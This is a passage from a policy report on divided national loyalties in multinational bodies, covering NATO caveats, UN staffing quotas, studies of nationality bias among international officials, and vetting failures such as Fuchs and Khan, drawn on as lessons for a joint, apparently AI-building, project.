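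France's break with NATO's integrated commands was never complete. French and NATO commanders agreed in 1967 how their forces would work together if France chose to fight, and France rejoined the commands in 2009. French officers have since held the strategic command at Norfolk, one of the two highest posts in the structure. France still does not take part in the Nuclear Planning Group.

### National limits in Afghanistan, and the radar crews of 2011

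NATO led the international force in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2014, and its commanders there spent much effort finding out which troops they could use for what. Germany, for example, kept most of its soldiers in the calmer north. At a summit in Riga in November 2006, the allies agreed to relax some caveats, the national limits on how their troops could be used, and to help one another in emergencies, but limits remained. Commanders could plan around the written ones but learned of others only when a contingent declined a request.

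German policy on radar aircraft shows how such limits worked. NATO owns a fleet of AWACS planes, airliners converted to carry a large radar, which fly from Geilenkirchen in Germany with multinational crews. About a third of the personnel were German in 2011, according to Pakistan Today's *Germany plans Afghan-Mediterranean AWACS shuffle*. When the planes began work over Afghanistan, Germany kept its people off them. In March 2011 the foreign minister told parliament that Germany had been concentrating on training, as agreed with the American commander, General David Petraeus, and that NATO's experts had given assurances that the flights could manage without Germans. The speech, published by the German Federal Foreign Office, also confirmed a ceiling of 5,350 German soldiers for the whole mission.

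On 17 March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians, with Germany abstaining. As NATO prepared to enforce an arms embargo and a no-fly zone, Germany took its ships in the Mediterranean back under national command on 22 March and pulled 60 to 70 airmen out of the AWACS planes there, according to the Atlantic Council's *Germany withdraws its forces in the Mediterranean from NATO command*. The airmen had been on a routine patrol against terrorism at sea. DW's *German AWACS answer* explains that Germany withdrew them to keep them out of action against Libya.

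Defence Minister Thomas de Maizière gave a legal reason as well as a political one. Once the planes moved from pure reconnaissance to possible combat support, German crews would need a mandate from parliament, the Bundestag, which the government did not want to seek. Germany's constitutional court had applied this requirement in 2008, when it ruled that the government should have asked parliament before letting German crews fly in the same fleet over Turkey during the Iraq war.

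To make up for the gap, Berlin offered the crews for Afghanistan that it had refused to send a few months earlier. On 25 March the Bundestag approved up to 300 soldiers for the flights by 407 votes to 113, with 32 abstentions, according to Stars and Stripes' *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya* (2011). The soldiers counted towards the existing ceiling. According to the newspaper, the deployment would free other NATO crews for Libya, though de Maizière denied that it was a direct exchange.

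This is a very clear case of the two chains conflicting, although nobody disobeyed an order. The German airmen followed a lawful national order, and NATO's commander had no power to countermand it. Bowie argued in his 1960 report that mixed crews prevent withdrawal. They worked in the sense that Germany could not have flown the aircraft away. But it could remove its people from the crews, and when a third of a fleet's personnel come from one country, their absence may affect every base, shift and specialism. Britain contributed its own AWACS planes to the same force, with crews drawn only from the Royal Air Force. A British refusal would have removed those aircraft and left the mixed fleet intact.

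So mixed crews protect the equipment and expose the operation. NATO managed in 2011 because other allies had trained crews to send.

### Turkey recalls its officers

Turkey recalled officers from NATO posts in 2016 for domestic reasons unrelated to any NATO operation. After part of the Turkish military attempted a coup on 15 July, the government purged the armed forces, including officers serving abroad. General Curtis Scaparrotti, then SACEUR, said in December that the NATO commands had lost about 150 Turkish officers to recall or retirement and that this had degraded his staff. Some officers refused to go home, and NATO's Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg, confirmed in November that several had applied for asylum in the countries where they were serving.

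Neither SACEUR nor the Council had any say in which officers left. A Turkish colonel at SHAPE held only a Turkish commission. If Ankara dismissed an officer, the officer also lost the NATO post, however highly the foreign commander rated the officer's work. By contrast, Yakimetz, the Soviet official who broke with Moscow while working for the UN, had a UN contract and could take a dispute over it to a tribunal.

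Turkey's recall of its officers is a more awkward precedent for a joint project than France's departure. De Gaulle gave notice, so the allies could plan. The Turkish government was dealing with a domestic matter, and the harm to its partners' staffs was a side effect. Trained understudies from other countries would have helped, but rules against using recalls as leverage would not, because Ankara was not trying to get anything out of NATO.

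### What officers say about working for two masters

Research on multinational headquarters is mostly about how the work gets done. Sjøgren and Nilsson (2025), in *Multinational Mission Command*, interviewed 33 senior NATO leaders about mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. NATO made this its overarching command philosophy in 2022. The leaders described difficulties in getting people from different armies to understand one another. Sjøgren and Nilsson conclude that NATO commanders lack some of the means that national commanders use to make mission command work. They recommend discussing doctrine together, holding exercises that let officers practise taking sensible risks, and using simpler language.

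In *Entering the war machine*, a study of a multinational NATO headquarters, Sjøgren (2025) notes that each nation is responsible for its officers' professional education, so a commander cannot assume that the staff share an understanding of doctrine or planning. Each headquarters has to build that shared understanding itself, and it risks alienating part of the staff if it imposes local standards that depart from current NATO doctrine.

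These are problems of trust and habit. A Danish officer who hesitates to use the initiative an American general has offered may be thinking about Danish training or a Danish promotion board, or may have misunderstood the English. These explanations look the same to an observer, and the interviews were not designed to distinguish them.

The closest thing to a test of national bias concerns the European Union. *Parallel Chains of Command in European Union Operation Headquarters* (Ekman, 2012) reports an experiment with 180 civilian and military professionals in fields related to crisis management. It varied how prominent the participant's country was in the operation, how familiar the participant was with the available units, and how close the participant's ties to the home country were. Participants significantly favoured their own country's units when they knew them better than the foreign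 ones, and when those units were a minority in the multinational force. Military and civilian participants did not differ significantly.

The effect of familiarity suggests that some national bias arises without instructions from a government, because people choose the unit they know. Joint exercises might reduce that kind of bias, but replacing officers with civilians probably would not. Ekman's second result is harder to interpret, since an earlier study of a working EU headquarters found national perspectives most common among staff from countries that were prominent in the operation. Participants in the experiment also faced none of the real pressures, such as calls from their governments or promotions that depended on their answers.

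There is little evidence on loyalty itself. Sjøgren and Nilsson studied a style of command, and Ekman studied choices between units in an imagined EU operation. Neither measured how often NATO staff officers receive private guidance from home or what they do with it. Ellison wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet made a sufficiently broad study of relations between civil and military authorities in NATO, let alone of its individual officers. The recalls of 2011 and 2016 show that officers usually leave when their governments recall them, as their contracts require, but they don't show whose interests shape draft plans in routine work.

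### How far allies share intelligence

NATO allies do not share all their intelligence, even though they share a headquarters. Member governments issue the clearances that NATO staff need, and each national intelligence service decides what to release to the alliance. Larsen, then research director at the NATO Defense College, wrote the introduction to a paper on the subject by the Dutch author Jan Ballast. It quoted a CIA researcher's 1984 remark that NATO and intelligence were "a contradiction in terms". Larsen listed differences of language, culture and equipment among the obstacles to sharing intelligence, along with deeper ones: allies saw different threats, had different interests and distrusted one another politically.

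When Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the alliance had no tactical warning, according to a Military Committee report that Ellison quotes, and its officials relied mainly on the press. Ellison blames NATO's planning guidance more than national services withholding intelligence. The guidance required planners to watch Soviet political intentions, and intelligence gathering did not increase as the troops massed.

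NATO appointed its first intelligence chief, an assistant secretary general, on 21 October 2016 and created a joint civilian and military division for the work. In 2025 the Council and the Military Committee received nearly 100 intelligence briefings, on subjects that included Russia's war in Ukraine and the Middle East. That figure reflects finished assessments and does not show how much intelligence each ally withholds. Only the ally's own service knows that, and it does not tell the officers who work alongside its nationals in Brussels or Mons.

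NATO depends on the United States more than on any other member, and Ruiz Palmer and Simón put surveillance and reconnaissance first among the capabilities that Europeans lack. In January 2026, Defence Matters reported that the United States planned to cut about 200 posts in NATO bodies, including the Intelligence Fusion Centre in Britain, the special operations command in Brussels and a naval headquarters in Portugal. The number is small compared with the roughly 80,000 American military personnel in Europe, but the cuts matter because an American analyst at the Fusion Centre knows what US agencies hold and whom to ask for it. A replacement from another country would have to make that request from outside.

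## Sharing out posts and checking whether staff favour their home state

NATO's members bargain over who gets which command, as they did in February 2026. The United Nations has too many members (193) to do this, so it shares out many of its professional posts by a formula. The UN Charter requires the Secretary-General to hire for efficiency, competence and integrity first, and to give "due regard" to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. The formula turns that second duty into a number for each country. Nobody can tell from that number whether one country holds the most important posts, or whether officials favour their home state once hired.

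### The UN's desirable ranges

Each member state has a "desirable range", a lower and an upper limit on how many of its nationals should hold the posts that the system covers. These are posts at professional grade and above that the regular budget pays for, except language posts and a few other groups. According to a 2018 United Nations review, the General Assembly set the present weights for these ranges in December 1987. There were 2,700 such posts in 1988. The United Nations' *Overview of human resources management reforms* (2014) gives a figure of 3,500 for June 2014.

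The formula splits these posts into three pots. It divides 40 percent equally among the member states, 5 percent in proportion to population, and 55 percent in proportion to what each state pays into the regular budget. Let B be the number of posts and M the number of member states. For a state with a share p of the members' total population and a share c of the budget:

midpoint = (0.40 × B ÷ M) + (0.05 × B × p) + (0.55 × B × c)

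The range extends 15 percent above and below the midpoint, or 4.8 posts if that is more, and its upper limit is at least 14 posts.

In 2014, 1,400 posts were divided equally among 193 member states, giving China 7.25. China had about 19.4 percent of the total population, which gave it 34.03 of the 175 posts shared out by population. It paid about 5.15 percent of the budget, which gave it 99.10 of the 1,925 posts shared out by contribution. These add up to a midpoint of 140.38. The range extended 15 percent, or 21.06 posts, either side of the midpoint, so China's range was 119 to 161. Chinese nationals held 71 posts in the system, 48 below the lower limit.

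| State, June 2014 | Equal share | Population | Contribution | Midpoint | Range | Nationals in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7.25 | 34.03 | 99.10 | 140.38 | 119–161 | 71 |
| Japan | 7.25 | 3.08 | 208.54 | 218.87 | 186–252 | 83 |
| Italy | 7.25 | 1.48 | 85.62 | 94.35 | 80–109 | 129 |
| Kenya | 7.25 | 1.11 | 0.25 | 8.61 | 4–14 | 35 |

Financial contributions carry the most weight in the formula, which is why Japan's range was higher than China's. Small and poor states rely on the share that every state receives equally. In 2014, fifteen states had no staff in the system and another 38 were below their range, but the Secretary-General calculated that 342 recruits from these states would bring every state up to its lower limit.

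The system leaves out most people who work for the UN. In a statement published by InDepthNews, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, complained that the UN tracked geography for just over 3,000 of the Secretariat's 38,000 posts. A United Nations budget committee reported in February 2025 that another 1,289 posts had entered the system at the start of 2024, and that the number of underrepresented states had risen from 34 to 39. The number of posts in the system also changes with the budget. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, proposed abolishing or downgrading more posts in 2027, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026). At the 2014 rates, removing 100 posts from the system lowers China's midpoint by about four posts.

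People who are not staff can escape a quota. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency in Montreal, had 652 staff at the end of 2024, according to ICAO (2025). Another 270 people worked there who were not staff, including 70 "gratis personnel", whose services the agency gets free. A joint project that applied its quota only to staff would leave a similar gap, which would let a government send as many people as it liked.

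Governments also want quotas because they expect underrepresented countries to distrust an organisation, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. In *Birds of a feather*, Heinzel, Richter and colleagues (2021) surveyed senior civil servants in more than 100 countries about the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. They tested several possible reasons why officials might think the two bodies biased, including having too few compatriots on the staff. The clearest result was that officials who shared the institutions' economic views were more likely to think them impartial.

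### Who holds the posts that decide

Suppose five states set up a joint project with 1,000 staff and give each state 200 posts. Ten of the posts control the project: the director and deputy director, the heads of hiring and site security, the administrator of the computer accounts, three engineers who approve design changes, and two who sign off the final tests. Nationals of State A hold six of these posts: the head of hiring, the head of security, the accounts administrator and all three engineers who approve changes. The director comes from State B.

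State A's nationals could approve an alteration without any foreigner seeing it, keep inquisitive colleagues out of the building and choose the next recruits. The yearly staffing table would still show State A with exactly 20 percent, and the other members might be pleased that the director was not one of its nationals. The UN's formula would not reveal State A's influence, because it counts a new junior officer and an Under-Secretary-General as one post each.

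If the project drew the ten names at random from the whole staff, State A would get six or more of them about six times in 1,000. At least one of the five states would do so about 3 percent of the time. That is rare enough to justify asking questions, though State A may have the best security engineers. The project could cap each state's share of the ten posts and require that the person who proposes a change and the person who approves it come from different countries.

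Some governments keep particular senior posts for their own nationals, a practice called ringfencing. The UN General Assembly has called for an end to it in more than 15 resolutions since 1980, according to *Ringfencing and the General Assembly* (2023) by Blue Smoke, a newsletter on UN appointments. Yet French officials ran UN peacekeeping continuously from 1997 into the 2020s, and Chinese diplomats have headed the department of economic and social affairs since 2007. Ramesh Thakur, a former senior UN official, told the news agency IPS that member states should demand a report every two years on which regions hold the posts in the top three grades. He thought having to produce the figures would make the Secretary-General more careful.

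*Who Runs the International System?* (2019), by Paul Novosad and Eric Werker, uses the longest record of such posts, covering the Secretariat's most senior officials from 1947 to 2007. It found that small, rich democracies, especially the Nordic countries, held far more senior posts than their size would suggest. Countries tended to hold more posts if they were democratic, spent more on diplomacy, or had greater economic and military strength, and they tended to keep the influence they had. Novosad and Werker treat the number of a country's nationals in these posts as a measure of its power, an assumption their data cannot test. The first two Secretaries-General, Lie and Hammarskjöld, were Norwegian and Swedish, but Hammarskjöld's UN is not regarded as an instrument of Sweden.

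A country also gains staff at lower levels when one of its nationals leads an organisation. Across 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, having a national as head or deputy head raised the number of a country's professional staff by about 4 percent a year. At that rate, a country with 100 professionals would have about 120 after five years. The estimate comes from comparing each country with itself at the same agency over time, after accounting for changes that affected all countries in a given year. The number of support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally, did not change.

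Money explains part of the gain. Home governments gave larger voluntary contributions when one of their nationals was in charge, and donors can often tie such money to particular programmes and supply people to run them. Countries that voted like the leader's country in the General Assembly also gained staff. Leadership posts are not assigned at random, but the number of staff from the leader's country had not been rising unusually before the appointment, which makes it more likely that the leader caused the increase. The data do not separate junior from senior posts or show what the extra staff did. They also cover only people appointed for a year or more, as does the latest edition of their yearly source, the UN Chief Executives Board's *Personnel Statistics* (2025). A joint project could guard against this effect by keeping its director out of decisions to hire compatriots and by counting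 the posts that a member's donations pay for.

### Whether staff favour their home state

The World Bank lends governments money for projects, and the governments hire suppliers under the Bank's rules. A Bank employee called a task team leader supervises each project, sometimes in their own country. Heinzel (2022), in *Divided loyalties*, used these home-country assignments to look for favouritism. He matched more than 50,000 contracts, from 1,729 projects in 139 countries between 2000 and 2017, with the nationality of the leader who oversaw each one. He compared contracts that the same leader oversaw at home and abroad, so that differences between leaders could not produce the result.

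Firms from the borrowing country won about 80 percent of the contracts. Their chance of winning was 19 to 21 percentage points higher when the team leader was from the same country. The gap shrank to about 6 points in the strictest comparison, which also controlled for everything specific to a country in a given year.

The Bank wants local firms to win more contracts because the profits and wages then stay in the country, so a rise in local winners is not in itself evidence of favouritism. Heinzel also counted "red flags" for corruption, mainly restricted bidding, in which the buyer shuts out some or all competitors. Restricted bidding was 7 to 8 points less common when the leader worked in their home country, though there was no difference in the strictest comparison. He concluded that these leaders use their local knowledge to find good local firms without bending the rules.

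The evidence that local knowledge explains the rise is weaker than the evidence for the rise itself. If knowledge were the reason, foreigners with long experience of a country should produce the same effect. In Heinzel's data they did at first, but the link disappeared in the strictest comparison. A mild preference for compatriots, acted on through open tenders, would fit the data about as well. Restricted bidding is also a crude red flag, because almost half of all the contracts had it and someone can write the specification for an open tender to suit one firm. In the strictest comparison, the margin of error is wide enough that restricted bidding could have been about 5 points more common under leaders working in their home country.

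At many other UN organisations, the staff choose the suppliers themselves, as the staff of a joint project probably would. Purchasing figures from 20 such organisations for 2013 to 2018 show that firms from donor countries won more business. Staffing accounted for part of this link, since bigger donors had more nationals on the payroll and countries with more nationals sold more. Having a compatriot as head of the organisation gave a country's firms no advantage, so the influence seems to come from staff below the head. But these figures do not connect any official to any contract, and the pattern may have another explanation, since a country with a strong engineering industry may supply both good engineers and good equipment.

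Officials also differ for reasons unrelated to nationality, and tests for national bias have to allow for that. In *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis followed 835 IMF mission chiefs, the officials who negotiate the Fund's loans, from 1980 to 2016, and coded 15,790 of the policy conditions attached to those loans. Because most chiefs handle several countries, the researchers could measure how far each chief departed from the normal number of conditions in other countries and use that to predict the number in a given loan. A chief who was one standard deviation stricter than average on this measure attached about 6 percent more conditions, or roughly two more per loan.

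Political outlook also mattered. In Haiti, a left-leaning chief negotiated a loan programme in 2006 with no conditions that opened up markets. The right-leaning successor added five in 2007, all about privatisation, and the next chief kept only one in 2008. Yet Lang and colleagues found no significant effect of personal bias on loans to countries that vote with the United States in the General Assembly. They attribute this to powerful governments stepping in when they care about a case and leaving the officials alone when they do not. Such governments have less need of a compliant official because they can get their way through the Council.

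These comparisons can mislead if managers choose who goes where. Clark, Dolan and Hanson (2025), in *Individuals in Institutions*, traced the postings of 3,643 World Bank team leaders and 431 IMF resident representatives. Officials with Western nationalities, degrees from elite universities or experience at very large companies tended to go to richer and more powerful countries. Lang and colleagues checked for this problem among mission chiefs and found that a country's economic and political circumstances did not predict the leanings of its next chief. Heinzel's design controls for fixed differences between leaders, but the Bank may still assign leaders to their home countries for projects where local firms would have done well anyway.

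Lang and colleagues' method comes from research on how severely different judges sentence similar offenders. International judges provide some of the most direct evidence on how nationality affects decisions, because they sometimes vote in public on cases involving their own governments. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found strong evidence in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005) that judges favoured the states that appointed them, and also states about as wealthy as their own. The Court's rules allow a state with no judge of its own to appoint one for its case, so some bias of this kind is openly built into the system.

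Erik Voeten's 2008 study of dissents at the European Court of Human Rights found no evidence that judges voted along geopolitical lines, but some evidence that those with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own governments. This is consistent with the history of UN contracts, in which officials who depended on a government for their next job had the most reason to please it.

All of these studies measure averages, but a single disloyal act can also harm a joint project. One rigged contract among Heinzel's 50,000 would have changed the overall share by 0.002 of a percentage point. A government could also tell its engineer to behave impeccably for years and then approve one altered component, and the engineer's record would look better than most. Statistical checks can catch habitual favouritism, such as a reviewer who is always slightly more lenient on parts from home, but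 not a single act under instruction.

Even habitual favouritism takes a lot of data to detect. Suppose reviewers pass 80 percent of foreign parts and 86 percent of parts from their home state, a gap as large as the one in Heinzel's strictest comparison. An analyst would need about 600 decisions of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and more if a few reviewers made most of the decisions. A small project might take years to collect that many.

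### Records to keep from the start

Heinzel could do his work because the World Bank publishes its contracts. But he had to establish the nationality of team leaders himself, from CVs and personal websites, and succeeded for only 1,598 of 3,246. A joint project could avoid this by recording, from its first day:

- everyone with access, whether staff, secondee, contractor or gratis, with their nationalities, who pays them, and when their contract ends;
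- who holds each post that can approve a change, admit a person, hire or sign off a test, including anyone filling in for a few weeks;
- for each decision on a supplier, component, recruit or design change, who proposed it, who reviewed it, who approved it, what they turned down, and which member stood to gain;
- how the reviewer came to have the case.

The project should choose reviewers at random when several people are competent to do the work. Home and foreign reviewers would then see similar cases, which would remove the doubt that Clark and colleagues raise about postings. The project could also send a random sample of reviewed items to a second reviewer of another nationality who has not seen the first verdict. The analyst would then have two judgments on each of these items, and the second review might occasionally catch a bad approval.

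International bodies already collect some of this data. The United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025) is a yearly analysis of its staff, and ICAO's governing Council examines annual figures on recruitment decisions. A project with secrets could not publish such detail, but it could give every national delegation the same complete copy so that no member could alter the record unnoticed. Those copies would need protection because a foreign intelligence service would want a list of the people who can approve changes.

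## Vetting people across governments: Klaus Fuchs and after

Everyone on such a list would need a clearance, and the members of a joint project have to agree on who grants it. A person's home state holds the police files and tax records, and its officers can question old neighbours and employers. But the other members have most reason to doubt the home state, because it may have sent the person to collect secrets or may only want its candidate to get the job.

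### Who does the checking

International bodies usually leave vetting to the person's home state. Under a 1997 agreement on the security of information, each NATO member clears its own nationals before they start work that involves anything classified confidential or above, and NATO's headquarters relies on the result. In the European Union, the national authority only investigates, and the EU institution that employs the person decides whether to grant access.

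Home-state vetting tests whether people are loyal to their home state. It can catch a French engineer who spies for Russia, but not one whom the French government has told to copy files. The other members could not learn from the KGB's checks on Soviet nominees for UN jobs whether those nominees would be loyal to the UN.

The host state could vet everyone instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines an American-led allied project to build advanced AI in which US security agencies would run personnel security. All staff would then face one standard. But the host's officers would know little about an applicant's life abroad, and Belfield notes that a clearance can involve questions about finances, sexual preferences and drug habits. The host's intelligence service could use the answers to blackmail its partners' engineers. The host would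 also gain a veto over the other members' staff, much as the United States sought to have Americans it thought disloyal removed from the UN in 1952.

A joint office with officers from several members would take that veto away from the host and could ask every candidate the same questions. But it would have to request police files from the home states, which could leave things out.

### What Britain knew about Fuchs

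Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled the Nazis for Britain in 1933. The following year the German consul in Bristol told the local police about his politics. British officials later gave the report little weight because it came from a Nazi government.

In 1941 Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, wanted Fuchs in Birmingham to help with the theory of an atomic bomb. In an account quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, Peierls recalled some difficulty over clearance at first and being told not to tell Fuchs what the work was about. Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*, found that officials cleared Fuchs despite the concerns of MI5, the British security service, and that Peierls had vouched for him. The checks took months. According to Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a post on an independent historian's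 blog, Peierls took Fuchs to Cambridge to meet a member of the project's technical committee before Fuchs had full clearance.

Britain accepted this risk knowingly. Kassimeris and Price report that, because winning the war came first, it cleared a significant number of scientists with communist beliefs whom it would have refused in peacetime. That was a defensible choice for a country that needed physicists and would soon be fighting on the same side as the Soviet Union. But Britain later passed the risk on to the United States, which had not chosen to accept it.

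British officials also accepted assurances that nobody enforced. Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist, had led the communist students in Berlin, and the British authorities interned him twice and suspected him of being a dangerous communist. When he joined the atomic research group in Cambridge at the end of 1941, the security services raised a question, and the department that employed him answered that he would not work on the more secret of the project's two parts. *The Viennese Connection* (Brown, 2009) uses files that Britain has since released to show that the Cambridge scientists in fact discussed everything freely. It identifies Broda as an atomic spy whom historians had previously missed.

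### How a British clearance became an American one

Fuchs went to the United States in 1943 with the British mission to the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, let the mission's members in because British officials had assured him that British security had cleared them all. In March 1944, after the FBI asked who the British were, the Manhattan Project gave it Fuchs's name. The project reported his move to the Los Alamos laboratory that August, but never asked for an investigation. Under an agreement of April 1943, the FBI did not investigate people connected with the bomb unless military intelligence asked it to.

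The United States therefore had two services that could have looked into Fuchs, and each had a reason not to. Britain told the Americans only that he was cleared, without mentioning MI5's concerns or the wartime bargain behind the decision.

After the war, the United States again accepted Britain's clearance of Fuchs. In October 1947 a British office in Washington asked the new US Atomic Energy Commission to clear him for a visit, and the commission did so by letter about two weeks later, without asking the FBI to check him. The McMahon Act of 1946 had cut Britain off from most American atomic secrets, but the commission still accepted British and Canadian clearances, and those countries accepted American ones.

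Henry Arnold, the security officer at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, reported concerns about Fuchs in late 1946. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months from January 1947 but found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. In May 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers for communist connections but kept Fuchs, who ran its theoretical physics department.

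### What he passed on and how he was found

The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* dates Fuchs's offer to spy for the Russians to 1942, though most biographers put it in 1941. Either way, the first security checks could have found his politics but probably no spying. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses* includes part of his confession. At first he meant only to tell the Russians that work on a bomb was under way. They wanted details, so he gave them mainly his own results, and at Los Alamos he gave them much more. In June 1945, a few weeks before the first test, he handed his courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Estimates of the time he saved the Soviet programme are usually a year or two.

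American codebreakers exposed Fuchs. Their VENONA programme decoded wartime Soviet telegrams, and by 1949 these pointed to someone in the British mission who had passed on documents in 1944. MI5's two main suspects were Fuchs and Peierls, who had vouched for Fuchs. In August 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission gave the FBI the paper that one telegram described, and its author was Fuchs. He confessed to MI5 after several interviews. On 1 March 1950 a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison after a 90-minute trial.

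Canadian investigators had found Fuchs's name in the notebook of a man they questioned about Soviet spying in 1946, and had passed the notebook to Britain. According to Hansard (1950), the record of Parliament, the Lord Chancellor had to correct an earlier denial of this in the House of Lords. He said that later events had given the name a significance it did not have at the time. This is a fair defence, because the name was one of many on a long list.

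The home state also controlled access to Fuchs after the vetting failed. An FBI agent flew to London as soon as Fuchs was charged, but British law barred the agent from questioning a prisoner awaiting trial. After the trial, MI5 wanted its own interrogator to regain Fuchs's confidence first, and the Home Office, which had custody of him, was unwilling to give a foreign service access. The FBI did not question him until 20 May, when he identified photographs of Harry Gold, his American courier. The bureau complained that the delay had held up its search for his contacts. Governments that agree to accept each other's clearances should also agree on who may question a suspect and how soon.

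Britain and the United States suspended their atomic talks with Canada when Fuchs was arrested, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), an account by the British government's historians. To reassure Washington, Britain introduced positive vetting for atomic work, which meant actively investigating each person instead of mostly checking existing files for adverse entries. Officials also tapped the telephones or opened the letters of several of Fuchs's colleagues, some of whose careers suffered, according to Kassimeris and Price. Such suspicion would be worse in a joint project, where one government's spy would draw attention to all his compatriots.

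### Khan at a subcontractor, and two spies in NATO

Host-state vetting failed in the Netherlands in the 1970s. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up Urenco in 1970 to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin it as a gas to separate out the kind that reactors and bombs need. In 1972 an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. The Dutch authorities gave him only a limited clearance, but he soon visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, and in 1974 he spent 16 days there translating secret German centrifuge documents into Dutch.

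Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister that year to offer his help with a bomb. A colleague, Frits Veerman, saw centrifuge drawings at his house and warned the firm. In late 1975 Khan left for Pakistan and did not come back, and the designs he had copied became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict over a faulty summons. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch economics minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him.

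In the cases of Fuchs and Khan, the security of one state's secrets depended on another state's check. Fuchs's British clearance gave him access to the American designs he took, and Khan took German designs from a Dutch workplace. The German government had no way of knowing that Khan, a subcontractor's translator, was reading them. A joint project's vetting rules therefore also have to cover its suppliers, since a government that wants the project's secrets may find a small engineering firm easier to infiltrate than the main site.

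Spies inside NATO had passed security checks by their own governments. Rainer Rupp, a West German economist, worked at NATO headquarters in Brussels from 1977 and gave East Germany secret documents until the end of the Cold War. Investigators identified him only in 1993, with the help of East German records and former officers. Herman Simm did more damage to the vetting system itself, because he worked for Russian intelligence while running the security department of Estonia's defence ministry and heading the national authority that handled clearances and protected NATO documents. Every ally that accepted an Estonian clearance during that time relied on his office. An Estonian court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison in 2009.

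After Fuchs's conviction, the FBI sensibly proposed that a foreign service clearing someone for American atomic work should send a written report, and that the person should complete a questionnaire the FBI could examine. A joint project could go further. The home state would send its findings and doubts in a common format, a joint office would interview the candidate and decide, and the host would have to support any objection with evidence. Services would omit some details to protect their informants, but even a short report that Fuchs had been a communist and that MI5 had hesitated to clear him would have given Groves more information than he had.

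### Would nationality have picked them out?

In 1950, American critics blamed the Fuchs case on foreign staffing. Senator John Bricker said, "I've always opposed the use of foreign scientists on atomic projects." Belfield notes that Fuchs was a British citizen by then and that several of the other atomic spies were American, including the Rosenbergs and the Greenglasses. David Greenglass was an army sergeant who did weapons work at Los Alamos.

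| Spy | Citizenship | Who cleared him | Who received the secrets | What exposed him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | British, born German | Britain | Soviet Union | Decoded telegrams |
| Alan Nunn May | British | Britain | Soviet Union | A Soviet defector in Canada |
| David Greenglass | American | United States | Soviet Union | Confession of Fuchs's courier |
| A. Q. Khan | Pakistani | Netherlands | Pakistan | A colleague's suspicions and his own conduct |
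| Rainer Rupp | West German | West Germany | East Germany | East German records and officers |
| Herman Simm | Estonian | Estonia | Russia | A counter-intelligence inquiry |

Only Khan spied for the state whose passport he held. A ban on foreign citizens would have excluded him but none of the other five. A ban on the foreign-born would have excluded Fuchs as well, but also Peierls and Otto Frisch, whom Brown describes as enemy aliens when they worked out in 1940 that a bomb might need only a few kilograms of uranium. Nunn May, born in Britain and educated at Cambridge, would have passed either test. Political belief would have been a better guide to the atomic spies, but many communists in wartime laboratories never spied for anyone.

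Vetting exposed none of the six, but this is weaker evidence against vetting than it seems, because a list of known spies leaves out anyone whom vetting turned away. The list also comes mostly from the Cold War, when the Soviet Union could recruit believers in its cause in many countries. Khan's case may be the closest match to a joint project between rivals. A government can easily reach its own nationals, pressure their relatives, and offer them a distinguished career at home. Nationality is therefore a reason to look closely at a person's ties, but a weak reason to turn the person away.

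### What a good check does when spies are rare

Suppose, using invented figures, that a joint project employs 2,000 people, 10 of whom are spies, and that a security check flags 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of honest staff. The check would flag 8 spies and about 100 of the 1,990 honest employees. About 108 people would then be under suspicion, most of them honest, while 2 spies would still be trusted.

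About one flagged person in 13 is a spy. If the project dismisses everyone on the list, it loses nearly a hundred honest specialists. Investigating them with a second, equally accurate check whose errors are independent of the first's would cut the list to about 11 people, 6 of them spies. But it would also clear one or two spies whom the first check had caught, leaving 3 or 4 spies in the project.

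Now suppose one member supplies 400 of the 2,000 staff and 5 of the 10 spies, so its nationals are four times as likely as other staff to be spies. Barring all 400 would remove those 5 spies and 395 honest people, or one spy for every 80 people barred. That ratio is much worse than the check's, even though nationality does predict spying in this example.

Governments cannot publish true detection rates, because nobody knows how many spies a check has missed. The rate would also vary with the kind of spy. If the home state vets a spy it sent itself, the 80 percent figure would drop to nearly zero.

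The two remaining spies would struggle to take control of the project, but either could still leak its main secret. Vetting can reduce the number of spies, but restricting each person's access is needed to limit the damage from those it misses.

### How AI developers vet now

AI companies hire people far faster than governments clear them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that ordinary commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. Such checks would have missed nearly everything that mattered about Fuchs. A government clearance also looks at debts, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and may involve a polygraph.

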